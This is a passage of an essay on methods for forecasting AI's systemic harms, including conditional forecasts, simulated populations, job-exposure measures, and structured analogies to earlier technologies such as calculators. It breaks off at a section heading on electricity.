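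Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) ask in *AI Mismatches* whether a planned system can perform as well as its task requires. Mediocre speech recognition is good enough for voicemail, where the listener can guess the garbled words, but not for a court transcript. They derived seven charts from 774 examples of AI applications, including 261 cases of harm, to help teams spot such gaps before building anything. Using the charts would probably stop some bad projects early, but it would not have flagged the tool that wrote cover letters or the models that found security flaws, because both performed their tasks well.

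In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) looked specifically for systemic harms, using an exercise called the Futures Wheel. Participants write an idea in the middle of a page and ask, "If this occurs, then what happens next?" They then ask the same question about each answer, usually for three rounds. Fröhling and colleagues used AI agents as the participants and ran the exercise 30 times for each of four products. These ranged from chatbot companions, which are already in wide use, to an app for ordering one's own death, which is only a concept. The agents proposed 103 distinct systemic risks.

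The researchers also ran the exercise with 42 experts and 42 laypeople, some of whom had AI assistance. In one set of human ideas, as few as 24% were systemic. Experts named fewer risks than the agents, but other experts judged the experts' risks more likely. This is to be expected, because each further round of the wheel adds another condition. If each of three steps has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the final outcome has a 12.5% chance. Agents readily continue to the third round, where the systemic harms are, but somebody still has to work out which of the chains of events would occur.

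### Conditional forecasts and the technological horizon

An entry in a list of possible harms is more useful if it states under what conditions the harm would occur. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), the safety report that accompanied GPT-4, warns that if several banks relied on GPT-4 when thinking about risks in the economy, their decisions might become correlated and create a systemic risk that did not exist before. A banking regulator can act on this warning without knowing how likely the harm is, by tracking how many banks use the same model.

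In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Seth Lazar (2025) defends this kind of forecast as a modest alternative to predicting how the world will go. He argues that forecasters should ask which features of a system make good or bad outcomes more likely, given the society that will use it. Lazar limits the exercise to a "technological horizon", the possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from what they know about today's AI and institutions. Beyond that horizon, forecasters who imagine an arbitrary future system can reach almost any conclusion, and they have even less to go on if they also imagine a different society.

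Lazar's main example is AI agents that carry out complex tasks without direct supervision. Writing in April 2025, he thought they might stall because they were too unreliable, match a competent person at a computer, or far surpass one. A forecaster can work out the consequences of each possibility without predicting which will happen. Lazar expects, for instance, that capable agents would concentrate power further because large platform companies already dominate the economy. He presents this as one pressure among several, not as a prediction of the outcome.

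Holding society fixed is a problem because the size of a systemic harm depends on how society responds. A forecaster who assumed that employers would keep reading cover letters as before would have concluded that AI-written letters help applicants. Forecasters have to hold people's incentives fixed but let their behaviour change. Lazar's method allows this because it counts economic incentives as part of the environment, but forecasters then need a theory of the labour market as well as knowledge of the model.

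The horizon also becomes less useful as AI becomes more powerful. Lazar thinks that even AI that transforms nearly every part of society may lie within the horizon, because it would probably resemble today's systems and arrive in a world still much like ours. He concedes that if AI is going to affect everything, holding everything but its capabilities constant may be the riskier way to forecast.

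Another philosopher, Alfred Nordmann, raised an older objection in *If and Then* (2007), a paper about nanotechnology. He argued that ethicists would begin with a remote possibility, such as technology that enhances the human brain, and then say that society must confront some consequence of it. In doing so, they came to treat the possibility as something that was going to happen and that people had to deal with now. In the cover letter example, this is the mistake of forgetting the condition and preparing for a harm as if its probability were 80%, when it is really 52%. The error is far larger when the condition is remote. If the condition has a 1% chance and the harm cannot occur without it, the true probability is 0.8%.

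Lazar replies to a related complaint by arguing that conditional projections cannot plausibly add to the hype about AI. This is logically right, since "if A, then B" does not imply A. But Nordmann's objection is about what readers do with such sentences, and a careful author has little control over that. Printing the probability of the condition next to the forecast helps.

The objection is also weaker when the condition could plausibly be met. According to the system card, experts who tested GPT-4 found it less effective than existing tools at discovering new security flaws. Three and a half years later, AI had helped uncover so many flaws that IT departments were rushing to patch them. Someone who had asked in 2023 what would happen if models became good at finding flaws would have had much more time to prepare than someone who waited for evidence that they could.

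OpenAI also commissioned a conditional forecast before it released GPT-4. It worried that the release would speed up competition between AI developers and lead them to lower their safety standards, a danger it called acceleration risk. It asked forecasters chosen for their records in forecasting competitions how changes to the timing, publicity and commercial terms of the release would affect measurable signs of acceleration. They predicted that delaying the release by another six months would reduce acceleration, as would publicizing it more quietly than GPT-3.

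These were predictions about OpenAI's options, and the forecasters do not seem to have recommended any of them. OpenAI writes that it spent six months on safety work before the launch partly because it was concerned about acceleration. It released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and the system card mentions no further delay. OpenAI also says recent releases had shown that a quiet announcement achieves little when a product offers something new that anyone can use. This may refer to ChatGPT, which it had introduced as a research preview four months before GPT-4.

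This conditional forecast was well designed in one respect, because the condition was a choice OpenAI could make and nobody would mistake it for something inevitable. But nobody can score the prediction about a longer delay to GPT-4's release, because that delay never happened. OpenAI also did not publish how large an effect the forecasters expected, though slowing the race by a week would call for a different decision than slowing it by a year. OpenAI described its approach to forecasting acceleration as still experimental.

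### Artificial populations

A forecaster who doesn't trust their own reasoning about how people will respond to a new technology can simulate a population instead. They create a few thousand artificial people or firms, give each some characteristics and a way of making decisions, and let them react to one another. They run the simulation many times with the technology and without it, and compare the results. Unlike the tools that list harms, a simulation can in principle show effects that no single user would notice.

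A model published by the sociologist Mark Granovetter in 1978 shows why such forecasts are hard to trust. He used it to explain riots, but it also applies to the adoption of technology. Suppose 100 firms are considering whether to replace their junior staff with AI. The first will do it regardless of what the others do, the second will do it once one other firm has, the third once two others have, and so on up to the last, which waits for 99. The first firm acts, which prompts the second, and so on until all 100 have replaced their staff. But if the second firm waits for two others instead of one, the first firm acts and nobody follows. No survey of employers would be accurate enough to tell these two groups of firms apart.

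Language models offer a new way to determine how simulated people behave. The builder tells a model to respond as a person of a certain age, job and temperament, instead of writing a rule for each decision. Buçinca and colleagues mention two early examples. Horton used a language model to replicate past studies in behavioural economics, and Park and colleagues filled planned online communities with simulated members so that designers could improve the communities' rules before real people joined.

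Replicating an old experiment with simulated people is weaker evidence than it appears, because the results may have been in the model's training data. Even if they weren't, success would show only that the model can imitate people in situations they have already faced. And if every simulated person runs on the same model, they may all make the same mistake, whereas real people's mistakes partly cancel out.

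A proper test would fix the simulation before a system's release and compare its output with what happened afterwards. The results would come too late for the decision about that system, but could inform decisions about later ones. Forecasters would need many such tests, since a simulation can be right once by luck. Galdin and Silbert's model of the freelance market is among the best grounded of these simulations because they fitted it to real bids and hires, but its predictions about wages have not yet been confirmed.

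Fröhling and colleagues describe a proposal by Rahwan and colleagues to study how real people behave in simulated environments that contain a technology that does not exist yet. Proponents of the method think it becomes informative only from about the fourth of nine levels of technical maturity, because participants have too little to react to at earlier levels.

### Measuring the exposure of jobs

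Researchers have perhaps put more effort into forecasting AI's effect on jobs than any other systemic effect. They usually break each occupation into tasks, judge which tasks AI could do or speed up, and add up the results. The share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up is called the job's exposure.

*GPTs are GPTs* (2023), which appeared in the same month as GPT-4, supplied a widely used version. It counts a task as exposed if a language model could cut the time a worker needs for it by at least half without loss of quality. Human annotators and GPT-4 itself applied this rule to the tasks in a US government database of occupations. They sorted them into tasks that a language model speeds up by itself, tasks that it would speed up only with additional software, and tasks that it would not speed up enough in either case. The main measure gives full weight to the first group and half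 weight to the second. For a job with *n* tasks, *a* of them in the first group and *b* in the second,

*exposure = (a + 0.5b) / n*.

Take an invented job with ten equally important tasks, that of an assistant in a small letting agency:

| Effect of a language model | Tasks | Weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds up the task by itself | Writing adverts, answering routine emails, summarising inspection notes | 1 | 3 |
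| Speeds up the task with extra software | Booking viewings, matching payments to accounts, checking references, tracking repairs | 0.5 | 2 |
| Does not speed up the task enough | Showing flats, inspecting damage, handing over keys | 0 | 0 |

The job's exposure is 5/10, or 50%. It would be 30% if only the first group counted, and 70% if the second group counted in full, as it would if the extra software already existed. The half weight is a compromise between these two and isn't based on any measurement of how quickly companies build such software.

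With an exposure of 50%, the assistant may save much less than half of the working week. Suppose the three tasks in the first group take eight hours of a 40-hour week, and the model halves that time. The assistant saves four hours, or 10% of the week. The measure counts tasks, not hours, and excludes the time needed to check what the model has written.

The definition matters just as much for the whole economy. *GPTs are GPTs* estimated that language models alone could speed up about 15% of all tasks in the United States to this extent. The estimate rose to between 47% and 56% when it included software that companies might build around the models. A newspaper could have reported either number as the share of work that AI would affect.

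Two earlier estimates of the share of jobs at high risk of automation differed widely. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, asked machine-learning experts to judge whether each of 70 occupations could be fully automated. They trained a statistical model on the answers and applied it to 702 occupations. They estimated that 47% of US employment was in occupations with at least a 70% probability of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, used the same threshold and estimated about 9%, both for the United States and on average across 21 countries.

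Most of the gap between the two estimates comes from how the researchers treated workers in the same occupation. Frey and Osborne gave them all the same probability of automation. Arntz and colleagues used a survey of what individual workers do, and found that people with the same job title do quite different tasks, many of which are hard to automate.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Of 100 bookkeepers, 20 only process invoices, and their jobs have a 95% probability of automation. The other 80 also advise clients, and their jobs have a 65% probability. The average is 71%, so a study of occupations would put all 100 at high risk, while a study of individuals would put only 20 at high risk. The results differ even though both calculations are correct and use the same assumptions about what the machines can do.

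Frey and Osborne's 47% was an estimate of the share of US jobs that could technically be automated, not of how many people would lose their jobs. But people often cited it as a forecast of unemployment, which is another case of the slide Nordmann described, from what is possible to what is expected. It did badly as a forecast, because US employers had about 20 million more people on their payrolls ten years after the paper.

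### Testing a measure on earlier technologies

Michael Webb, in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (2019), tested whether a measure of exposure predicts anything before relying on it. His measure compares the wording of patents with descriptions of jobs. For example, if many patents in a technology mention diagnosing disease, jobs that involve diagnosis count as more exposed to that technology. This avoids asking experts to guess, and because patents go back decades, Webb could calculate the same measure for older technologies.

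He did so for industrial robots and for software, and compared the results with changes in US occupations between 1980 and 2010. Employment and wages fell in the more exposed occupations relative to the others. He then applied the measure to AI, and it indicated that AI would mostly affect highly educated and well-paid workers, whereas robots had mostly affected people with less education.

Webb's forecast deserves some credit because few forecasts of AI's social effects have been tested this way. The test shows that the measure could pick out the occupations that robots and software would change. Concluding that exposed occupations will also shrink this time requires assuming that employers will use AI much as they used those technologies, and the test cannot support that assumption. The patents also date from 2019 or earlier, before language models could write a usable letter.

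### Why exposure does not settle who gains

The same saving of time can destroy jobs or create them. Suppose AI reduces the labour needed for each unit of some service by 20%. Suppose also that labour is the only cost, that competition forces firms to pass on the whole saving, and that wages stay the same. The price then falls by 20%, and customers buy more. How much more depends on the price elasticity of demand, *ε*, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If it is constant, employment changes by a factor of

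*0.8 × 0.8^(−ε) = 0.8^(1 − ε)*.

Employment falls by about 11% if the elasticity is 0.5, stays the same if it is 1, and rises by 25% if it is 2. A measure of exposure is the same in all three cases, because it describes what the model can do to a task and contains no information about customers.

Even when employment in an occupation holds steady, individuals may gain or lose. If AI takes over the simple parts of a job, the people who can do the difficult parts may become more valuable, while beginners lose the work they used to learn from. If it takes over the difficult parts, more people can do the job, which helps newcomers but hurts the wages of people who spent years acquiring the skill. The *GPT-4 System Card* cited evidence that AI had improved the skills of call-centre workers, but also warned that later models might displace people.

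Hoffmann, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), similarly found that harm in recorded incidents was only weakly related to a system's capability. For both incidents and jobs, much of the outcome depends on who uses the system and for what purpose.

### What has happened to exposed workers

Two 2025 studies that compared exposure with employment records appear to contradict each other. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, teaching and journalism, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Many of the workers used chatbots, often with their employer's encouragement, but two years after the launch of ChatGPT this had made no measurable difference to their earnings or hours. The estimates ruled out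 average effects larger than 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time, far less than the exposure of their jobs might suggest.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records from ADP, which runs payroll for many US employers. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, using the measure from *GPTs are GPTs*. Since late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed, after allowing for changes that affected a whole firm. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. Pay hardly changed for either group.

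Both findings can be true. Someone who already has a job may keep the same hours and salary while their employer stops hiring graduates. A comparison between workers who use chatbots and those who don't will easily miss graduates who were never hired. Denmark and the United States also have different labour markets, and an average over all ages hides a change among the youngest workers.

The American result is less certain as evidence about AI. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic, which would especially hit young programmers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same pattern when they left out technology firms and computing jobs, so these events are probably not the whole explanation. Exposed occupations may still differ from others in some further way that mattered in those years. Both studies also describe the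 effects of chatbots up to 2024 or 2025, so they are a poor guide to the effects of AI agents that complete long tasks alone.

In the American study, employment of young people fell in occupations where AI mostly carried out tasks for its users, and not in those where it mostly helped them do the tasks themselves. This distinction is the study's most useful detail for a forecaster, but the exposure scores could not capture it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues drew it from records of how people were using Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, and nobody could have collected those records before Claude's release.

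## How an argument from a comparable technology works

Webb found that jobs exposed to robots and software had shrunk. Anyone who concludes from this that jobs exposed to AI will shrink too is arguing by analogy. Such an argument has three steps:

1. An earlier technology (the source) had certain features and led to a certain harm.
2. The new technology (the target) has the same features.
3. The target may therefore lead to a similar harm.

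The premises can be true and the conclusion false, so the strength of the claim depends on what "may" means. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), the philosopher Paul Bartha distinguishes two readings, one in which the conclusion has some degree of probability and one in which it merely deserves investigation. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in a laboratory, such as its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metal. Pointed metal attracted electricity in the laboratory, so Franklin guessed that it would attract lightning too, and added, "Let the experiment be made."

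Franklin needed only the weaker reading, in which an analogy suggests what to investigate, because somebody could test his guess. Nobody can run the experiment for a systemic harm before release, so people are tempted to treat the analogy itself as the result. Weidinger and colleagues keep to the weaker reading and recommend loose comparisons only for deciding where to start looking.

### Which features have to match

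Suppose that pocket calculators made schoolchildren worse at arithmetic. A teacher might infer that chatbots will make them worse at writing. In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), the philosopher of science Mary Hesse built on work by John Maynard Keynes to divide this kind of comparison into three parts. The positive analogy is what the two cases share, and the negative analogy is where they differ. The neutral analogy consists of facts about the first case that may or may not hold for the second.

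| | Calculators (source) | Chatbots (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Give pupils an answer without the working | Give pupils an essay without the drafting |
| Negative analogy | Do sums and nothing else | Can also explain a subject or comment on a pupil's own draft |
| Neutral analogy | Pupils still had to do some sums by hand | Nobody knows how much pupils will still write by hand |
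| Harm | Worse arithmetic (assumed) | Worse writing? |

Hesse also examined how the entries within each column relate to one another. The rows of the table show how similar the two technologies are, but the teacher's argument works only if something listed in the calculator column caused the harm at the bottom.

Bartha turned this into two requirements in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010). The shared features must be clearly connected to the outcome in the source, and there must be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target. In the calculator example, pupils presumably got worse at sums because they practised less, so the analogy depends on whether pupils who use a chatbot write less. If a school's chatbot doesn't write essays and only asks questions about the pupil's draft, the analogy breaks down, even if the product resembles a calculator in other ways, such as price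 or screen size.

Hesse required a causal connection between the properties two things share and the further property inferred from them, which Bartha considers too strict. Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity and guessed that it shared a thirteenth, attraction to pointed objects, though he knew of no cause linking the twelve to the thirteenth. In 1934, the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also relieve pain, and it did. Both guesses were reasonable without a known mechanism, but both led straight to tests. For harms that nobody can test in advance, Hesse's stricter rule seems better, because the forecast depends more on the comparison.

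John Norton, another philosopher of science, doubts that any general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones. In *Norton's material theory of analogy*, Bartha (2020) summarises his view that each inference gets its force from a particular fact about the cases, not from its form. For example, Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon and inferred that they were mountain tops catching the sun. The inference was good because light and shadow work the same way on the moon as on Earth.

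If Norton is right, a forecaster who knows the relevant fact hardly needs the comparison. For example, a forecaster could infer from Spence's signaling theory that AI would devalue cover letters, without finding an earlier technology that had done something similar. Bartha objects that the underlying fact is often unclear, and that Norton's account then offers no way to judge the analogy. With a new technology, the fact is usually unclear. People suspect that the trouble with calculators was lost practice, but they don't know enough to predict what chatbots will do.

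### Why counting similarities proves little

John Stuart Mill thought that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, there is a 90% chance that they will agree in any other. The probability then depends on who writes the list. If calculators and chatbots agreed in nine of ten listed properties, an opponent of the comparison could add ten differences by naming ten languages that only chatbots can write in, such as French and Spanish. The two technologies would then agree in nine properties out of twenty, and the probability would fall to 45% without any new evidence.

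Making two cases more similar can make the conclusion of an analogy less likely. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which some people take as a sign that there could be life on Mars. Mars today is freezing, so it resembles Antarctica more than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold makes it harder for life to survive, so the microbes are better evidence for life on ancient Mars than for life on Mars today.

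A difference between two technologies can strengthen an argument from one to the other. Suppose that calculators harmed students' arithmetic even though exams still tested it without calculators. If schools responded to chatbots by dropping unaided writing from their exams, chatbots would be less like calculators in that respect, but the case for expecting them to harm students' writing would be stronger.

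### Metaphors, base rates and precedents

Metaphor is one of several kinds of reasoning that look like analogy but support different conclusions. It presents one thing as another without specifying which parts correspond. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) quotes the mathematician George Pólya, who called two systems analogous "if they agree in clearly definable relations of their respective parts". By that standard, "AI is the new electricity" is a metaphor until somebody says which effects of electricity they mean and what caused them.

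*AI is Like…*, a literature review by Matthijs Maas for the Institute for Law & AI, collects 55 metaphors and analogies for AI. They describe what AI is (a brain, an alien), how it works (an agent, a parrot), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal), what they use it for (a weapon, a judge) or its side effects (a pollutant). Maas treats metaphor and analogy as more or less the same because research suggests that people process them in similar ways.

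Maas argues that these descriptions affect policy at every stage, from which inventions get funded to how judges apply the law. For over a decade, the US military described the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land, sea, air and space. According to Maas, this enlarged the military's role in computer security and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. Comparisons with asbestos and genetically modified organisms also influenced the early debate about nanotechnology.

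Courts also have to choose between comparisons. Artists who sued the makers of image generators described the generators as collage tools that store compressed copies of pictures. Critics replied that the generators store no such copies and are more like an inspector who measures every artwork. A court that accepts the collage comparison is more likely to find that the makers infringed copyright. If a court treats a chatbot as a kind of search engine, its maker might receive the protection from liability that US law gives to websites hosting other people's words.

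It is hard to tell how much metaphors influence policy. Most of Maas's evidence is cases in which a metaphor accompanied a policy, and officials may sometimes have chosen the metaphor to suit a policy they already wanted. Maas also cites an experiment by Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in which people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured policing and punishment, while those who read about it as a "virus" put more emphasis on public-health approaches. But a majority of the virus group still favoured policing and punishment, though a smaller one than in the beast group.

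An analogy used as a forecast can be wrong. Maas writes that a metaphor or analogy cannot in some sense be "wrong", only more or less suitable for a purpose, which is reasonable for slogans but too generous to forecasts. In one of Maas's own examples, some people debating whether to publish AI systems that others could misuse have drawn a comparison with software security, where publishing a flaw has traditionally helped defenders because they can then fix it. But Maas points out that the social weaknesses such AI systems exploit can be much harder to patch than software, or impossible. The comparison therefore fails Bartha's second requirement, and anyone who relied on it would make a false prediction.

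A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a defined class of past cases. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, retell an example from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had joined a team designing a course for Israeli high schools. Team members expected to need 18 to 30 months to prepare their proposal. Kahneman asked a member with long experience of such projects how similar teams had fared. About 40% had given up, and none of the others had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years to finish.

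That forecast required no theory of why such projects run late, only a fair number of past projects. A forecaster who wants a base rate for AI in schools has few past technologies to count, and has to decide whether, say, the overhead projector is comparable enough to include. A base rate drawn from only two or three cases is hardly different from an analogy, and the forecaster again has to ask whether the cases are alike in the ways that matter.

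Legal precedent has a different purpose. In 1932, Britain's House of Lords held that a maker of ginger beer owed a duty of care to a consumer who fell ill from a bottle containing a dead snail, which she could not have inspected first. A court later extended the duty to engineers whose careless repair made a lift collapse. Another court refused to apply it when a defective crane injured a workman, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects.

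The judges looked for critical differences, much as Bartha recommends, but they were deciding how to treat a harm that had already happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends precedent on the grounds that it makes the courts predictable while letting the law change gradually. If a politician argues that governments should license AI because they license medicines, this may be a good argument about fairness or consistency, but it is not evidence that AI will cause harm.

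### Structured analogies

People who reason from past cases often find one that supports what they already think and stop looking. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, officials relied on the record of Milford Haven, the Welsh port they considered most comparable. Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996, the tanker Sea Empress ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

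Green and Armstrong, who tell this story too, designed a procedure to prevent such mistakes, called structured analogies:

1. An administrator writes a short, unbiased description of the situation, with a list of possible outcomes where feasible.
2. The administrator recruits experts who probably know of similar situations, ideally at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many similar cases as possible, without considering yet how similar they are.
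4. The expert lists similarities and differences, scores each case from 0 to 10 for similarity, and matches its outcome to one on the list.
5. The administrator applies a rule to the answers to get a forecast, for example by adopting the outcome of the highest-scoring case.

The experts supply the information, and a rule is used to derive the forecast from it. In one questionnaire about a hostile takeover bid, an expert offered three cases from personal experience. A bank takeover scored 8, a merger of government agencies scored 4 and a merger of two facilities scored 3. Each case implied a different outcome for the bid. The rule selected the outcome implied by the bank takeover, which was that the bid would succeed at about the original price.

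Green and Armstrong tried the procedure on eight real conflicts, most of them disguised, including a nurses' pay dispute, a threatened strike in professional sport and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. Experts chose from between three and six outcomes for each conflict. The final version of the paper, *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007), reports the same main results as the 2004 version, which gives more detail. These are averages across the eight conflicts:

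| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 46% |
| Structured analogies, experts with only one case | 38% |
| Structured analogies, experts with two or more cases | 56% |
| Structured analogies, experts with two or more cases and direct experience of the closest | 60% |

Experts with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse with the method than those with less experience. Discussing the problem with colleagues made no real difference. When experts made their own predictions after listing their cases, they were right 42% of the time, a little less often than the rule. They went against their own analogies 22 times, and only 25% of those predictions were correct, whereas the rule would have been right 45% of the time.

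Green and Armstrong also tested four ways of pooling all the analogies, with or without similarity weights. The pooling methods were right 39% or 40% of the time, compared with 46% for the rule that used only the closest case. That may be because less similar cases add more noise than information, though with only eight conflicts the difference could also be luck.

The evidence is encouraging but limited. Structured analogies beat unaided judgement in seven of the eight conflicts, but much of the average gain came from the sports dispute and the dam, and the gain in the other six averaged less than five percentage points. The 60% figure comes from only 23 forecasts. Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to methods at random, so people who could recall several cases from their own lives may have been better at forecasting those conflicts anyway.

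Green and Armstrong suggest that the method might work beyond conflicts, but it may not work as well for technologies, for several reasons. A mediator can see dozens of pay disputes, while few people have seen even two technologies spread as widely as AI may. Whether a dispute leads to a strike is usually clear within months, whereas historians can argue for decades about how television affected children. Pay disputes also happen in much the same way year after year, but new technologies change society, so even two perfectly matched technologies would arrive in different societies.

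Sales of new products are an easier case, since companies launch many similar products and anyone can count the units sold. Forecasters often use the Bass model, in which some people buy a product on their own initiative and others because they see people using it. If *m* people will eventually buy the product and *N* have already done so, sales in the next period are

*(p + q × N/m) × (m − N)*,

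where *p* measures initiative and *q* measures imitation. A new product has no sales from which to estimate these numbers, so forecasters can borrow them from an older product.

A hypothetical product with a million eventual buyers and *p* = 0.01 sells 10,000 units in its first year, whatever the value of *q*. Once 100,000 people own it, the model predicts sales of 45,000 in the next year if *q* is 0.4, and 63,000 if *q* is 0.6. Two forecasters who took these values of *q* from different older products would therefore agree on first-year sales, but their forecasts would soon differ by 40%.

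*The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics products* (Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran, 2013) reports weaker results for this approach than those for conflicts. Green and Armstrong mention an earlier test by McIntyre, Achabal and Miller (1993), who used past cases to forecast sales during promotions. For the two products tested, the forecasts were no more accurate than an expert buyer's. If analogies don't predict product sales well, they are unlikely to predict a technology's effects on society precisely.

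### An example: AI in schools

Suppose that an expert has to forecast whether AI will harm learning in schools, and thinks of three earlier technologies. Everything in this table is invented, including the outcomes:

| Earlier technology | Similarity to AI (0 to 10) | Did it harm learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Calculators | 8 | Yes |
| Educational television | 5 | No |
| Online courses | 2 | Yes |

One way to combine the cases is to add up the similarity scores of the technologies that did harm and divide by the total of all the scores. This gives (8 + 2)/15, or 67%. If a colleague thinks AI is more like television than like calculators and swaps those two scores, the result falls to (5 + 2)/15, or 47%. Harm is now forecast as slightly unlikely instead of likely, though the two experts agree on every fact about the past. Under Green and Armstrong's rule, which uses only the closest case, the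 forecast would change from harm to no harm.

The outcomes matter even more than the scores. Hembree and Dessart (1986) pooled 79 studies of calculators in schools and found that pupils who used them alongside ordinary teaching generally got better at sums on paper, except in the fourth grade, where average pupils seemed to get worse. Someone who read this as "no harm" would be left with 2/15, or 13%, while someone who cared mainly about nine-year-olds might stay at 67%.

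The formula compares the cases only with one another and does not account for how good the best of them is, so these percentages also aren't probabilities. If the expert considered all three technologies poor comparisons and scored them 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the result would still be 67%.

Given Bartha's requirements, it is more useful to ask what caused the harm in each case. If calculators did harm by replacing practice, the expert should ask whether pupils will use AI to avoid practice. Researchers have begun to collect direct evidence on this. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, March 2026), a Stanford review, found 20 papers with strong causal evidence among more than 800. Students did better at maths practice, programming and writing while they had AI, but the effects were mixed when researchers tested them without it. Tools that guided students through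 the steps looked more promising than general chatbots that could give them the answer.

By November, the AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), an update of the same review, included 52 such papers. Schwartz (2026) reports in Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* that students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. Calculators do the work for students and educational television explains things to them, so both experts in the invented example may be right, each about a different use of AI. The mistake was to give "AI in schools" a single similarity score.

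The direct evidence also has limits. Much of the research in the March review involved adults, took place outside the United States or lasted as little as 20 minutes. Only five of the studies added in November took place in American schools, and the AI Hub for Education warns against generalising from them too broadly. Summaries of the wider literature may be worse. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of 39 papers that pool studies of AI in education. All 39 were favourable, but the auditors found serious flaws in this research.

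The findings have also shifted as researchers tested more uses. In January 2026, the economist David Deming could find only a few good studies, which clearly showed that AI without guidance harmed learning. In *The education of an AI skeptic* (2026), written in November after he had read more than 75 studies, Deming sees some cause for optimism. An analogy with calculators could have been useful before any of these studies existed, mainly as a reason to test students without the tool. It can still help with questions that experiments on individual students do not address, such as what happens to homework and exams when every pupil has a chatbot.

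### Matching past incidents to new products

*RiskLens* (2026) describes a tool that automates part of this reasoning. The tool's source cases are 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies, and its targets are new AI products. Given a description of a product, the tool finds the five most relevant incidents. A language model then writes scenarios of how something similar could happen with the product and suggests precautions. The user can correct any of this.

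The original version compares each product with each incident on eight features, including the type of technology, the field in which people use it, the scale of its operation and its intended users. It calculates a relevance score,

*score = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + β₉s + b)*.

Each *m* is 1 if the product and the incident match on a feature and 0 if they don't, and *s* measures how similar the two descriptions are in meaning. The weights *β* and the constant *b* come from training, and the function *σ* converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. For example, the weight is 1.178 for a match on the type of technology and 0.489 for a match on how users interact with the system, such as by voice or text.

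The tool counts similarities and weights them, which avoids the worst of Mill's problem only if the weights reflect what makes a past failure relevant. The researchers got the weights by having GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate 50,000 pairs of products and incidents and then training the tool to reproduce those ratings.

They compared the tool's results with those of a simpler method that matched descriptions by meaning alone. For a digital wallet, the simpler method found a dispute about the images Adobe used to train an image generator. The new tool found a case in which users of the chatbot service Character.AI could see other people's private conversations and account details. A wallet and a companion chatbot seem to have little in common, but both hold private data that a fault could expose.

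GPT-4o, which was not told which method had produced each incident, picked the new tool's choice in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%). On products from the following 20 months, it picked the new tool's choice 85.3% of the time, even though autonomous agents had risen from 1% to 18% of products. After 21 people tried the tool and said what it overlooked, the researchers added 13 features, such as existing safeguards and how the system failed. The revised version won 91.4% of comparisons, but the researchers had also changed the judging criteria, so this does not show that it was better than the original.

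GPT-4o both supplied the ratings for training and judged the results, which favours a tool built to imitate its opinions. The researchers partly addressed this by having one of them judge 50 of the comparisons and another check the answers. These judgements agreed with GPT-4o's 86% of the time. The 21 participants rated their own risk assessments higher after using the tool, but there was no control group, and people who spend another hour on a plan often think it has improved. The researchers also did not examine whether the products went on to have the failures the tool had suggested. The win rates therefore measure how relevant an incident seems, not how often the analogy holds.

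The weights in the expanded version are a further reason for caution. The three largest are for where people use the system, its field and its type of technology. The way the system failed, which should rank first if Bartha is right, ranks tenth of the 21 features. This may be partly because the training ratings explicitly rewarded a match in the field of application. Whether a harm spreads or stays contained ranks last, with a weight of 0.006, statistically indistinguishable from zero. That may hardly matter for a single faulty product, but whether a harm spreads is one of the first things a forecaster of systemic harm would want to know.

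## The technologies AI is compared with, and where each comparison fails

People who compare AI with an earlier technology often already have a policy in mind. According to *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay on environmental health regulation, those who choose nuclear weapons mostly want arms control and a small group of cleared experts, those who choose electricity want infrastructure and few restrictions, and those who choose social media want rules on content. The essay itself argues for comparing AI with chemicals. Having a policy in mind does not make a comparison wrong, but the comparison only works as a forecast if the cause of the earlier outcome is also present in AI.

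### Electricity

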